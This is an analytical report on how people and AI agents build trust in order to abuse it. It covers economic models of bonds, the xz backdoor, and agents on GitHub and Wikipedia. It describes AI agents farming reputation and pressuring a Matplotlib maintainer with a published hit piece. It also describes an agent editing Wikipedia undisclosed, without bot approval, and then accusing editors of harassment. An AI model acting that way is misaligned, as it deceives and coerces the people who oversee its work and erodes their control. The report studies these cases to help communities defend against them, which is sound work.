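| 100 | 5 | 40 | 36% |

With these numbers, a newcomer who handles less than about 22 units has nothing to gain from stealing, even without a bond. A market should therefore watch its established sellers more closely than its newcomers.

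By design, the threshold leaves out the future business that a thief gives up, so a seller who cares about the future may stay honest with a smaller bond. It also leaves out the cost of doing the work properly, which a thief saves. If good work cost 2 per round in the example above, the threshold would be 38%.

*Tempting the Agent* also solves the full problem, in which the seller looks ahead and its standing changes over time. One result is that theft is more attractive when the thief can carry on under the old name with a somewhat lower rating than when it must start from nothing, because much of the long record remains useful. An institution that lets a proven cheat keep an old account may therefore be making things worse. New names that are easy to get are still a danger, because a thief who can rebuild a record quickly loses little by starting again.

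The numerical results agree. The paper calculates the share of all combinations of *F* and *M* in which theft is the better choice, assuming a thief can take 70% of the business and the honest fee is 6%. That share generally falls when bonds are larger, when sellers are more patient, and when a thief has to start afresh. In one set of calculations with *β* = 0.9, *a* = 0.03 and very slow changes in standing, theft becomes more tempting as reputation grows if there is no bond. The formula implies that this stops once the bond passes about 14%, and with a large enough bond, theft isn't worthwhile at any level of reputation. When ratings change quickly, a better reputation can make theft more tempting at some levels and less tempting at others.

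Bonds also have drawbacks. If tying up money is expensive enough (*a* greater than 1 − *β*), a larger bond can make a seller with a lot of business more tempted to steal, although under the paper's assumptions it never turns an honest seller into a thief when standing is fixed. Bonds also lead honest sellers to put less effort into their work, because extra business is worth less to them. The paper therefore recommends the smallest bond that prevents theft. These results are calculated from a model whose parameters were chosen for illustration, and the paper leaves testing the model on data from real markets for AI agents to later work.

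### A participant who wants only the harm

Every deterrent in the last model depends on the attacker wanting something that the institution can take away. A profit-seeker may decide that years of fees are worth more than the theft. A saboteur values only the harmful act, so doubling the rewards of honest membership would not deter them. Neither would a ban after the attack, or having to start from the bottom with a new account.

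Sobel's enemy is closer to a saboteur than to a dishonest trader, because the enemy wants a good name only to deceive the receiver later. Friedman and Resnick also allow for malicious players who like to see others suffer, but treat them as a small, permanent share of the population. Dues don't reform these players, but they keep the others honest despite them. Friedman and Resnick observe in passing that if one malicious act could bring down a whole social order, it is hard to imagine that nobody would do it for fun.

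An attacker who wants money is a profit-seeker in this sense only if they have a use for their standing after the attack. The thief in the event-stream case wanted Bitcoin, but the package paid its maintainer nothing, so there was no honest income to give up. Someone who sells stolen data and moves on may care as little about a ban as a government that wants a backdoor in a rival's computers.

For such an attacker the calculation is short. Let *C* be the cost of building the record, including any bond the attacker will forfeit. Let *H* be what the harm is worth to the attacker if it succeeds, and *d* the chance that somebody stops it in time. The attack is worthwhile if

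(1 − *d*)*H* > *C*.

Suppose a convincing record costs $20,000 to build and a successful attack is worth $1 million to whoever ordered it (both figures are invented). The attack is then worth trying if its chance of success is above 2%. If the institution limits what one account can do, so that success is worth only $100,000, the attacker needs a chance above 20%. Raising the cost of the record to $200,000 would have the same effect, but if the institution did this by requiring extra work, honest newcomers would have to do it too. Of these figures, AI agents seem most likely to change the cost of the record.

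For a saboteur, a bond only adds to the price of an attack. The 36% bond in the earlier example deters a thief whose gain is limited to half the business in hand. A saboteur with the same account forfeits about 36 units, and will go ahead if the damage is worth more to them than that plus the other costs. The damage can be much greater than the business that passes through the account, so a bond based on turnover may be far too small.

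Detection reduces the saboteur's payoff only if it comes early enough to prevent damage. Finding the culprit a month later may help the victims and lead to an arrest, but an operator whom nobody can identify or reach has little to fear from being discovered late. A year of good patches may contain nothing suspicious, so a reviewer has a much better chance of catching the saboteur at the one patch that does the damage, if somebody still reads patches from trusted people.

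The risk of exposure also affects when a saboteur strikes. Waiting another month makes sense if the powers the account would gain outweigh the extra work and the risk of losing the account in the meantime. Suppose an attack would be worth 100 now and 110 next month, the month's work takes 2 off that value, and there is a 5% chance that someone unmasks the persona first. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 110 − 2, or 102.5, so the attacker waits. At a 10% risk, waiting is worth only 97, so the attacker strikes now. Once good behaviour can earn the account no more power, the attacker has no reason to wait except for a better target or a moment when nobody is looking. Limiting what trusted accounts can do may therefore bring some attacks forward, but those attacks will be smaller.

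## Open-source software

The attacker behind the XZ Utils backdoor did useful work for more than two years before doing any harm. This is the best-documented case in open source of someone building trust and then abusing it, and it began before AI agents could have done the work. Since early 2026, agents have been sending projects the same kind of small, harmless contributions that this attacker started with, and many projects have changed their rules on who may contribute.

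### The xz backdoor, 2021–2024

Lasse Collin designed the XZ Utils file format with some help between 2005 and 2008. It became widely used on Linux systems while he maintained the software as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from mailing lists and the project's public history.

On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project their first patch, which added a settings file for text editors. A month later, they sent a fix for an apparent problem in the build process. These patches and the ones that followed look harmless even in hindsight. Collin merged the first change credited to Jia Tan on 7 February 2022, and by 22 April he had accepted four patches.

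That day a stranger called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the mailing list that one of Jia Tan's patches hadn't been merged. In May another stranger, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of the software. Collin apologised for being slow and said that Jia Tan, who had been helping him off the list, might get a bigger role. In June, Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until there was a new maintainer. Collin replied that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems and other things limited what he could do. Ens offered sympathy and asked why Collin didn't hand the project over. On 29 June, eight months after the first patch, Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

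In the same message, Collin admitted that not much had happened in the code repository yet. At that point, Jia Tan's public record consisted of a few small patches. Collin seems to have relied more on Jia Tan's private help, and on the fact that no one else was offering any. The complaints made Collin's slowness seem unfair to users, and promoting the helpful volunteer was the obvious remedy.

Jia Tan's powers then grew over the next year and a half.

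| Date | Step | What Jia Tan gained |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2022 | Joined the project's organisation on GitHub | No special access, but a precondition for it |
| 30 November 2022 | Collin redirected bug reports to an address they shared | A public role as maintainer, and sight of users' reports |
| 30 December 2022 | Merged a batch of changes directly | Power to change the code without asking (this is the first evidence of it) |
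| 18 March 2023 | Built and published version 5.4.2 | Control over what users install |
| 20 March 2023 | Changed who receives reports from Google's automated bug-testing service | Early warning of faults the service found |
| 19 January 2024 | Moved the project's website | Control of the project's public page |

Jia Tan began merging changes directly 14 months after submitting a first patch, and published a release less than three months later. The attack came 11 months after that release. Between the two, another newcomer, Hans Jansen, contributed what looked like a speed improvement, which the backdoor later depended on.

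Jia Tan added the hidden code on 23 February 2024 and published it the next day in version 5.6.0. The code would have let the attacker run any command on affected systems without logging in. But most people get XZ Utils through a Linux distribution such as Debian or Fedora, so the attacker also needed the distributions to adopt the new version. Jia Tan emailed a Fedora developer about it. When users of Red Hat's distributions began to see errors caused by the backdoor, Jia Tan published a supposed fix, which Cox calls a misdirection, and then a second backdoored version on 9 March. Jansen reappeared in late March to ask Debian to update XZ Utils, and supporting emails came from several addresses with no other trace on the internet.

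The attacker may have been in a hurry by then. On 29 February a developer proposed a change to another Linux component that would apparently have defeated the attack, an idea people had mentioned publicly in January. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculated that the attacker knew about this and sped up as a result. If so, the attacker behaved like the saboteur in the earlier calculation, who stops waiting once the opportunity might disappear.

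Andres Freund, a software developer, reported the XZ Utils backdoor privately on 28 March, 33 days after the first bad release, and publicly the next day. He had found it by accident while tracing odd symptoms on his Debian machines, including logins that used too much processor time. The bad versions had already reached Debian's development branches and a test version of Fedora. Nobody had caught the backdoor by reviewing Jia Tan's changes, and it might have gone undetected if it had been slightly better made.

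Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the name stood for one person or several. Cox infers that Kumar and Ens were fakes, partly because the journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses appeared nowhere else online, not even in stolen databases. That is good circumstantial evidence. Some people have speculated that a government was behind the operation because it lasted so long, but its length doesn't show who was responsible.

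The claim that Jia Tan meant harm from the start is also an inference. The earliest sign of a plan is Kumar's first complaint, six months after the first patch, and it is a sign only if Kumar was a fake persona. The patches before then are equally consistent with an honest volunteer who later turned malicious, or an account that someone else later took over. Neither possibility affects whether the case is an example of the whole strategy, because every step that gave Jia Tan power came after that complaint.

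### What projects ask for

Few outsiders gain commit rights, as Jia Tan did. *How to Gain Commit Rights in Modern Top Open Source Communities?* (Tan, Gong et al., 2024) found that in a typical popular project on GitHub, fewer than 2% of developers who start without commit rights ever obtain them. An impostor's chances are probably better, since many contributors send a patch or two and never want commit rights.

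Only 43 of the 734 projects that Tan and colleagues examined documented how to obtain commit rights. One of them lets people apply by email with a list of five non-trivial pull requests that the project accepted without modification. Another asks for two medium-difficulty tasks and one hard one. A third looks for medium to large pull requests over the past six months, and a fourth expects maintainers to spend more than a quarter of their time on the project.

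Contributors earn trust by doing work for a project, and agents can now do most of that work. Besides code, the policies mention reviewing other people's changes, sorting bug reports, answering users' questions and being polite. A few of the criteria would be harder for an agent to meet, such as working for a company with a history in the project. Some projects require a sponsor, but a sponsor who has only exchanged messages with the candidate may know little more than the public record shows.

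Tan and colleagues followed contributors to Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs, and Terraform, which manages cloud services. In both projects, people became less likely to gain commit rights the longer they had been taking part. This may be because projects promote their most promising contributors early, so those still waiting after several years are mostly people nobody intends to promote. High-quality code, active reviewing and contributions to related projects all improved a contributor's chances, so an impostor who does excellent work may not need to wait as long as Jia Tan did.

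### Kai Gritun and the wide, shallow record

Kai Gritun, a new GitHub account run by an AI agent, began opening pull requests in February 2026. It opened 103 across 95 repositories in two weeks, and maintainers merged several. The account did not disclose on GitHub that an agent ran it. Socket, which sells protection against attacks through software components and so has a commercial interest in such threats, called the activity reputation farming. Nobody showed that the agent had done anything malicious.

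Jia Tan concentrated on one project, while Kai Gritun sent most projects a single pull request. One pull request is unlikely to earn commit rights. But GitHub shows an account's activity on a public profile, so the next maintainer can see what other projects have accepted. If the owner of a small package is tired of maintaining it, as event-stream's was, such a profile could be more than enough to gain commit rights.

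The agent also sent more than seven pull requests a day. A human volunteer would probably get discouraged if most of their pull requests weren't accepted, but an agent's operator loses very little with each refusal.

### How often maintainers accept agents' work

Open-source projects accept many of the pull requests that agents submit. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 closed pull requests that agents had submitted to repositories with at least 500 stars. Maintainers merged 6,774 of them (61%).

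Acceptance rates for agents' pull requests vary with the product and the sample. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), the average was 83% for OpenAI's Codex and 45% for GitHub's Copilot. Documentation was among the kinds of work accepted most often, at 92% for Codex. But *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports 68% for Copilot, in a sample limited to closed pull requests that somebody other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than human ones from the same popular repositories, and merged work done with Anthropic's Claude Code less often than the same developers' own work.

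None of these figures measures how often projects accept pull requests from an unknown agent acting under its own name. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) notes that Codex, Claude Code and Cursor open pull requests through the account of the developer who launched them. Some of those developers may be trusted members of the project. In the same data, only 39.7% of agents' pull requests drew a review or comment from any account other than the author's. A high acceptance rate may therefore partly reflect insiders merging their own agents' work.

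A track record does seem to help get changes accepted. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li et al., 2026) studied 1,262 changes in which agents tried to make software run faster. Projects merged 57% of those that reached a decision. The rate was between 31% and 37% where the agent had little or no record in the repository, and 70% where it had a long one. "Agent" here means a product such as Codex, so the result reflects trust in a brand more than in a persona. Some projects also accept agents' changes much more readily than others, which could account for part of the difference. Still, the paper cites a 2014 study of 659,501 pull requests in which a person's earlier dealings with a project raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did.

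Qi and colleagues then reran 30 of the merged changes. Eighteen delivered the promised improvement, three fell short of it, and nine made no significant difference or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 changed how the program behaved on inputs that the existing tests didn't cover. Nothing suggests that anyone meant harm, but a project had accepted each change, apparently without anyone fully checking its effects. Five merged pull requests are therefore weaker evidence of competence than the five correct fixes in the earlier example.

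In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-value AI output. They found 1,786 in 76 repositories, up to the end of July 2026. Projects had merged 0.6% of them. Maintainers had already condemned everything in this sample, so that rate doesn't measure how agents fare in general, but the reasons they gave show why they reject agents' work. Many of the changes duplicated other work, didn't fix the problem or broke the project's rules on AI. Maintainers rejected or flagged 82 because of the contributor's profile and 117 because they looked AI-generated, and suspected only three of being malicious.

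A careful impostor would avoid most of these mistakes, and agents are making fewer of them. De Icaza (2026) estimates in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* that about 80% of the pull requests SwiftTerm receives involve AI, and writes that the fixes went from plainly wrong to roughly right over the past year. Maintainers who rely on bad code to identify agents will therefore catch fewer of them.

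If an unknown agent got 35% of its pull requests accepted, it would need to submit about 14, on average, to get five accepted. At Kai Gritun's pace, it could submit that many in two days. Getting one project to accept five non-trivial pull requests without changes would take longer, and the maintainers might lose patience first. But it would probably take much less time than the eight months Jia Tan spent before Collin's message.

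### Pressure on the maintainer

An agent whose work is rejected can try to make rejecting it unpleasant. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a pull request with a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it. The agent then published an article attacking him by name and linked to it from the discussion. It demanded, "Judge the code, not the coder" (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*).

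In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives two reasons for the refusal. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, to limit the burden on volunteers. He had also set this task aside for beginners to learn from, even though writing it up and measuring the benefit took him longer than making the change himself would have. After further discussion, the maintainers decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth merging, whoever submitted it.

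The pressure didn't get the code merged, and the agent later posted an apology. But Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly from people who had followed a link to its article without reading the full discussion. A maintainer with less support, or one in Collin's state of health, might have given in.

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". The operator said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, gave it little guidance after that, and neither ordered the article nor read it before it appeared. A file describing the agent's personality included an instruction not to back down when it was right. In a later post, Shambaugh puts the odds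 at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. These are one person's estimates, and the operator's story cannot be verified.

Like the xz attack, the MJ Rathbun case involved an attempt to get past a maintainer by making it personally harder to say no, though nothing suggests that MJ Rathbun wanted standing in order to abuse it. In 2022 somebody had to write Kumar's and Ens's emails over months and keep the personas distinct. MJ Rathbun, an agent, produced its article within a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity that also included the original pull request and the apology. In the AI Security Institute's incident, an agent invented a second persona to back up the first, as the xz attacker probably did.

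An agent can also apply quieter pressure by continuing to reply, since the reviewer runs out of energy long before the agent does. The agent in the Fedora case got a wrong fix merged this way. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) describes receiving what look like unedited AI answers to review comments within minutes, and finds this even more demotivating than the number of submissions.

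### Limits, disclosure rules and bans

Most of the new restrictions are meant to save maintainers' time. In *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, published in February 2026, GitHub explains that a contributor can now generate a pull request in seconds, while reviewing one takes as long as before. By then, GitHub had given projects the option to disable pull requests or accept them only from collaborators.

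In June, GitHub (2026) added a cap on how many pull requests someone without write access can have open in a repository, with a bypass list for trusted contributors. In August, it extended the cap to all of an organisation's repositories together (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). Since 28 October, maintainers can also automatically exempt people whose accounts are old enough or whose work the project has merged often enough (Chiang, *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, 2026).

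An operator can get around a cap on each account's pull requests by opening more accounts, and a cap does little about contributors who each send one bad pull request. The 1,786 pull requests in the slop study came from 1,074 accounts, and the median account had sent one. A cap does help against contributors like the one Lamb describes, who opened ten or more in a day at Apache DataFusion, a data-processing project. An agent could build up the record needed for an automatic exemption, but the exemption only allows more pull requests and gives no power over the code.

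The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, was instead receiving too many bad security reports. It had paid people to report security flaws since April 2019, giving out more than $100,000 in rewards and confirming 87 vulnerabilities. According to Chiang, the share of reports that were real vulnerabilities fell from over 15% in earlier years to under 5% in 2025, and curl ended the payments on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive to make reports up. It kept its pull requests open, because nobody needs to look at one until it has passed about 200 automated checks. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, quotes curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, as saying by April that the slop had stopped and that the project was receiving more and more good security reports, almost all made with the help of AI.

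Other projects have made rules about AI itself. Of 221 prominent projects on a tracking site that Chiang cites, 24 ban AI-generated contributions, and most of the rest accept AI-assisted work on conditions such as disclosure or human review. The Linux kernel asks contributors to name the AI tool and model in the commit message. The machine-learning library Transformers has refused AI-generated code from first-time contributors, so newcomers must also earn permission to use AI.

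These rules depend on contributors being honest about whether they use AI. Only 13.9% of the pull requests in the slop study disclosed AI use up front, and another 1.6% did after a maintainer asked. In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers that Zorz describes, about one in five contributors said they never disclose their AI use. Someone planning to plant a backdoor is unlikely to be more honest. A disclosure rule still gives a project grounds to remove an account it catches lying, but a ban on AI may mostly drive away people who admit to using it, while those who hide it stay.

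Some projects have gone much further. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that Flue and the drawing tool tldraw refuse all pull requests from outsiders, and that their maintainers use their own agents to make changes instead. Other projects let outsiders contribute only by invitation or after a trusted member has vouched for them. Lamb plans to concentrate on reviewing code from people who use the software. This is a sensible use of time because users have a reason to contribute, though an impostor can claim to be a user.

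### Judging the code or its author

MJ Rathbun's slogan has a reasonable argument behind it. A program runs the same way whoever wrote it. Maintainers can't reliably tell who or what operates a persona, and guesses based on style or a new account will sometimes wrongly flag an honest beginner. If a change is correct and useful, rejecting it because of its author leaves the software worse than it could have been.

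Shambaugh objects that accepting code is only part of what a project does. Time spent helping a beginner may produce a colleague in two years, and he thinks it would be wasted on an agent that won't be around. Another objection is that maintainers don't have time to judge all the code on its merits. If they receive 50 pull requests and can review only ten properly, they have to choose the ten somehow, and using what they know about the authors takes little time.

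The more serious difficulty is that reading code often fails to reveal what it does. Collin reworked Jansen's speed improvement before it was merged, and Cox still allows that the change could have been innocent on its own. Knowing who sent a change can help a reviewer decide how suspicious to be, but by early 2024 Jia Tan's record gave reviewers a reason to be less suspicious.

The principle of judging the code and not the coder would have been more useful for dealing with Jia Tan than with MJ Rathbun. Taken literally, it means that a longtime maintainer should face the same scrutiny as a stranger. People usually invoke it to get outsiders treated better, but Jia Tan, the xz attacker, benefited from being a trusted insider who could merge changes and publish releases without anyone else checking them. In the Linux Foundation survey, maintainers without formal rules said they handled AI-assisted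 code by trusting contributors they knew or by reading the code themselves, and about a quarter had no check at all.

Chiang similarly argues that the new restrictions can hold back a flood of bad submissions, but that attacks through software components mostly come from accounts or people a project already trusts. The malicious releases in the xz case and in Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through developers' packages, came from such accounts. Chiang worries that projects will mistake limits on outsiders for a security measure, when they actually lack people to review changes and careful control of permissions.

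The damage seems to come more from misplaced trust than from the volume of submissions. A cap on open pull requests would hardly have hindered Jia Tan, who took six months to get four patches accepted. But the two problems are partly connected. Collin was unwell and behind on his email when he promoted Jia Tan, and he told the mailing list that his resources were too limited to continue as before. A maintainer sorting through dozens of worthless submissions is more likely to be grateful for the one newcomer who seems competent, and has less time to check that newcomer's work. Limits on volume can help by reducing that pressure, provided that maintainers spend some of the time they save reviewing one another's work.

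Closing a project to all outsiders blocks the usual route to commit rights, but it also prevents the existing maintainers from seeing a possible successor's work. They may manage for years with the help of their own agents. But when the last maintainer wants to stop, they will have to abandon the software or hand it to somebody they hardly know, as Tarr did with event-stream.

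## Wikipedia

On the English Wikipedia, software grants newcomers their first extra powers, and people decide who gets the higher ones. At least one person whom Wikipedia had banned got through their review and became an administrator again.

### What the software grants and what people grant

Wikipedia's page on user access levels gives the thresholds, the powers and the number of accounts at each level in April 2024.

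| Level | How an account gets it | What it allows | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoconfirmed | Automatically, after 4 days and 10 edits | Creating articles, renaming pages, uploading files, editing semi-protected pages | About 2.38 million, most of them inactive |
| Extended confirmed | Automatically, after 30 days and 500 edits | Editing and creating pages closed to everyone below this level | 70,049 |
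| Autopatrolled | An administrator grants it | Creating articles that skip the usual check of new pages | 4,781 |
| Administrator | The community agrees, after examining the candidate's record | Deleting and protecting pages, blocking accounts, editing fully protected pages, granting most lower rights | 861 |
| CheckUser | The Arbitration Committee approves it | Seeing the internet addresses behind an account | 54 |

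The automatic levels also remove some checks. On certain pages, a new account's edits stay hidden from most readers until a reviewer approves them, while an autoconfirmed account's edits usually appear at once. People who edit through Tor, a network that conceals where a user is connecting from, must meet a much higher threshold of 90 days and 100 edits.

Wikipedia created the extended confirmed level mainly to carry out rulings by its Arbitration Committee, a panel of volunteers that settles the most serious disputes. The level keeps new accounts from editing pages on some of the most contested subjects. An account must average about 17 edits a day to reach it in the minimum time.

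Volunteers called patrollers check new Wikipedia articles. The autopatrolled right marks its holder's articles as already checked, which saves patrollers from reading the work of people who reliably write acceptable articles. The right matters a good deal here because nobody has to read the holder's next article.

Administrators have no more say over what an article contains than other editors do. But they can give most of the lower rights to other accounts, so an impostor who became an administrator could promote their own sockpuppets. Adminship is also a precondition for the most dangerous powers. Wikipedia had nine interface administrators, who can change the code that runs in other users' browsers, and it gives this right only to administrators who use two-factor login. Undoing an edit wouldn't repair the damage from malicious code that had already run, or from a leak of editors' internet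 addresses.

### Eostrix, 2021

In October 2021, the Arbitration Committee blocked an editor called Eostrix, who was standing for administrator and had 123 votes in favour and one against. It had concluded that Eostrix was a sockpuppet of Icewhiz, whom Wikipedia had banned. Artoria2e5, Bri and colleagues (2021) report in *The sockpuppet who ran for adminship and almost succeeded* that the decision wasn't unanimous and that little or no evidence was public. Their article appeared in *The Signpost*, a newspaper that Wikipedia's editors write. Icewhiz neither confirmed nor denied the accusation in reply to an email from *The Signpost*. On an outside discussion site, someone claiming to be Eostrix denied being a sockpuppet.

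The editor Beeblebrox said the scheme would probably have succeeded if one committee member hadn't "doggedly pursued this for quite some time". The vote then made the matter urgent. People on the discussion site noticed that Eostrix and Icewhiz both wrote "all be it" for "albeit". *The Signpost* found that Icewhiz's replies matched the tone and some of the wording of emails from 2019. This is at most evidence that the paper had reached the right person.

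If the committee was right, Icewhiz combined whitewashing with the first half of the strategy, which is to build trust. The Eostrix account won the support of well over a hundred voters and very nearly gained an administrator's powers. But *The Signpost* describes no harm that Icewhiz did with the account's standing, and nobody knows what Icewhiz would have done as an administrator.

One reader of the article estimated that Eostrix's 22,000 edits over two years, at two minutes each, took more than 700 hours, for a project that Icewhiz didn't seem to believe in. Another reader replied that only about 8,500 of the edits were to articles, and that 84% of those were automated. By that count, Eostrix had made 1,429 ordinary edits to articles, which would take about 48 hours at the same rate. The lower figure excludes discussions, which also help a candidate become known, and two minutes per edit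 is a guess. Still, a record that impressed nearly everyone who voted may have taken much less effort than the edit count suggests.

A third reader wondered who had fooled whom, since anyone trying to damage Wikipedia in this way has to spend years improving it. Salonen and Wiberg made a similar point about their board, which gains from a disloyal candidate's good behaviour. But the community spent time identifying the account, discussing it and dealing with the aftermath, and the second reader thought that time far outweighed 48 hours of useful editing.

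Several editors asked whether CheckUsers should examine every candidate for administrator. Others were horrified at the loss of privacy, until someone showed that officials already used the same data to verify election results. The opponents then argued that the data wouldn't have exposed Eostrix, and that it doesn't help without a prior reason for suspicion.

Some invented numbers illustrate the second argument. Suppose that five of every 1,000 candidates are sockpuppets, and that a check flags half of them along with 2% of honest candidates, who might share a network with a banned editor. For every 1,000 candidates, the check would flag two or three sockpuppets and about 20 honest people, so roughly one flagged candidate in nine would be a sockpuppet. That could justify a discreet second look, but it would hardly justify a block.

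The committee also has a reason to keep its evidence secret. As one reader remarked, telling Icewhiz about the spelling mistake would help him avoid it next time. Publishing the evidence would teach impostors what to hide, but withholding it means the committee must rely on its reputation to persuade people that it blocked the right account.

### Wifione and Lourdes, 2009–2023

The person behind Lourdes became an administrator twice. According to The Signpost (2023), their oldest known account dates from 2006, and a 2008 investigation exposed dozens of their sockpuppets. In 2009 they registered the account Wifione, which became an administrator in 2010. The Arbitration Committee banned Wifione in 2015, after finding that the account had done search engine optimisation (work meant to improve web search results) related to an Indian education company. The Wikipedian's *The Top 10 Wikipedia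 Stories of 2023 (Part 1)* describes this as paid editing and adds that Wifione bullied other editors.

Later in 2015 the same person registered another account, which they renamed Lourdes the following year. Lourdes stood for administrator in early 2017 and failed, then tried again in 2018 and won by 207 votes to 3. The owner took 2,282 administrative actions with the account, but hardly used it between 2020 and 2022.

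Lourdes also had a cover story that the account belonged to a semi-famous musician. In the confession that ended the affair, its owner described planting this supposed secret on an outside forum and getting Beeblebrox to worry about revealing it. People who believe they have discovered someone's identity have less reason to keep looking, and decent people will avoid questions that might expose a celebrity.

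On 1 November 2023, Beeblebrox asked the Arbitration Committee to act against Lourdes for pressing editors to change their votes on another candidate for administrator. In one message, Lourdes reminded an editor of having acted on that editor's earlier complaints, and asked the editor to reconsider their position. About a day into the case, Lourdes announced that they were Wifione and blocked their own account. Nobody had publicly connected the two accounts in eight years. The complaint was about bullying, and Lourdes might have lost their powers for that without anyone learning that they were Wifione.

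The Wifione episode fits the strategy of building trust in order to abuse it more closely than the Lourdes one does. Wifione did useful enough work to become an administrator, and worked for a company's benefit while holding the position. But administrators have no special control over articles, so it's unclear how much the position helped, though it may have made other editors reluctant to object. It's also unclear whether Wifione wanted the position in 2010 in order to help the company. The exposed sockpuppets show that Wifione was willing to deceive people, but they aren't evidence of a plan to use the position that way.

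None of the models of patient opportunists explains the Lourdes case. The account's owner spent years regaining administrator powers, used them for five years in what *The Signpost* calls productive service, then lost them in a quarrel over someone else's candidacy. *The Signpost* asked what the point had been, and the answer may be that the person liked being an administrator.

Under Wikipedia's policy on sockpuppets, adminship reflects trust in an individual, not in an account, and candidates must disclose their earlier accounts, privately if necessary. In practice, voters had only the accounts to judge when they gave Eostrix and Lourdes a combined 330 votes in favour and 4 against. A member of the Arbitration Committee resigned in 2009 after it emerged that he had hidden an earlier account (The Signpost, 2023).

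### TomWikiAssist, March 2026

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* doesn't give a total for the account's edits, but reports that it created several new articles, including a competent one on Long Bets, a site for wagers about the distant future. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026), the agent later claimed to have been editing "for weeks", which doesn't fit well with a start in March.

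Patrollers recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. One of them, SecretSpectre, left the standard warning for text that looks like a chatbot's. In *Being Flagged*, a blog post about the warning, the agent wrote that SecretSpectre had recognised a pattern and had not checked the citations (TomWikiAssist, 2026). The agent also maintained that it had verified its references, and that its errors were things like wrong years and badly formatted citations. Whether or not that is true, the patrollers caught the agent by its prose style, and an agent with a less recognisable style might have gone undetected.

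After the warning, the agent added a notice to its user page saying that an AI operated the account. It conceded in its blog post that the notice should have been there from the start. It had also never applied for the approval that Wikipedia requires of bots, so Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account. Another editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger safety features in Claude, the model behind the agent. According to The Wikipedian, the string silenced the agent the first time but not the second, after the operator had apparently changed the agent's code.

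Blocked accounts can normally still write on their own talk pages. When Lebleu came back to ask what the account was for, the agent replied at length and named its supposed operator. It then accused the editor who had tried to silence it of harassment, and asked uninvolved editors to file a formal complaint on its behalf. An administrator revoked its talk page access as well.

In a later post, *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), the agent accepted that the block was fair but objected to the questions about who was responsible. It wrote that its operator had set a general direction, that it had chosen the articles itself, and that no human had reviewed the edits before they went live. The operator, technology executive Bryan Jacobs, said he had thought important subjects were missing from Wikipedia. He also said he "might have suggested" blogging about the experience, so the blog is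 poor evidence of what the agent would have done unprompted.

Nothing suggests that TomWikiAssist was building a record in order to abuse it. The case is useful mainly as a test of whether Wikipedia notices agents, and TomWikiAssist said it was one when challenged. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, whose edits looked AI-generated. It had ignored warnings and edited a range of articles through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. Administrators blocked that account too.

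### The guideline of 20 March 2026

Arguments about AI text began well before either agent appeared. On 24 November 2025, Wikipedia adopted a guideline against using large language models (LLMs) to generate new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). The guideline didn't cover additions to existing articles.

On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia editors replaced a much narrower rule with one that prohibits using LLMs to generate or rewrite article content. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reproduces the two exceptions. Editors may have an LLM suggest basic corrections to their own writing, as long as they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use an LLM to help translate an article from another language's Wikipedia.

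Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports overwhelming support in a discussion involving more than 40 editors, which is consistent with the 40 to 2 vote Maiberg reports in *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and cause more disruption than a human could, even one using an LLM. David Lovett, a veteran editor, liked the idea but thought the rule wasn't strict enough.

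The guideline makes it easier to remove bad text, because an editor no longer has to show that each AI-written paragraph is wrong. It does much less to stop an agent that poses as a human editor and builds trust slowly. Such an agent could repair broken links and categorize articles for a year without generating any article text. It would still need approval as a bot, but an operator who intends to deceive Wikipedia is unlikely to apply.

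### Edits made to reach a number

Some people make trivial edits to reach Wikipedia's thresholds. Wikipedia's page on user access levels mentions this as one of the rare reasons for removing extended confirmed status, which the user must then apply to get back. None of the agents described so far made trivial edits for this purpose, and TomWikiAssist instead started with whole articles, which patrollers check.

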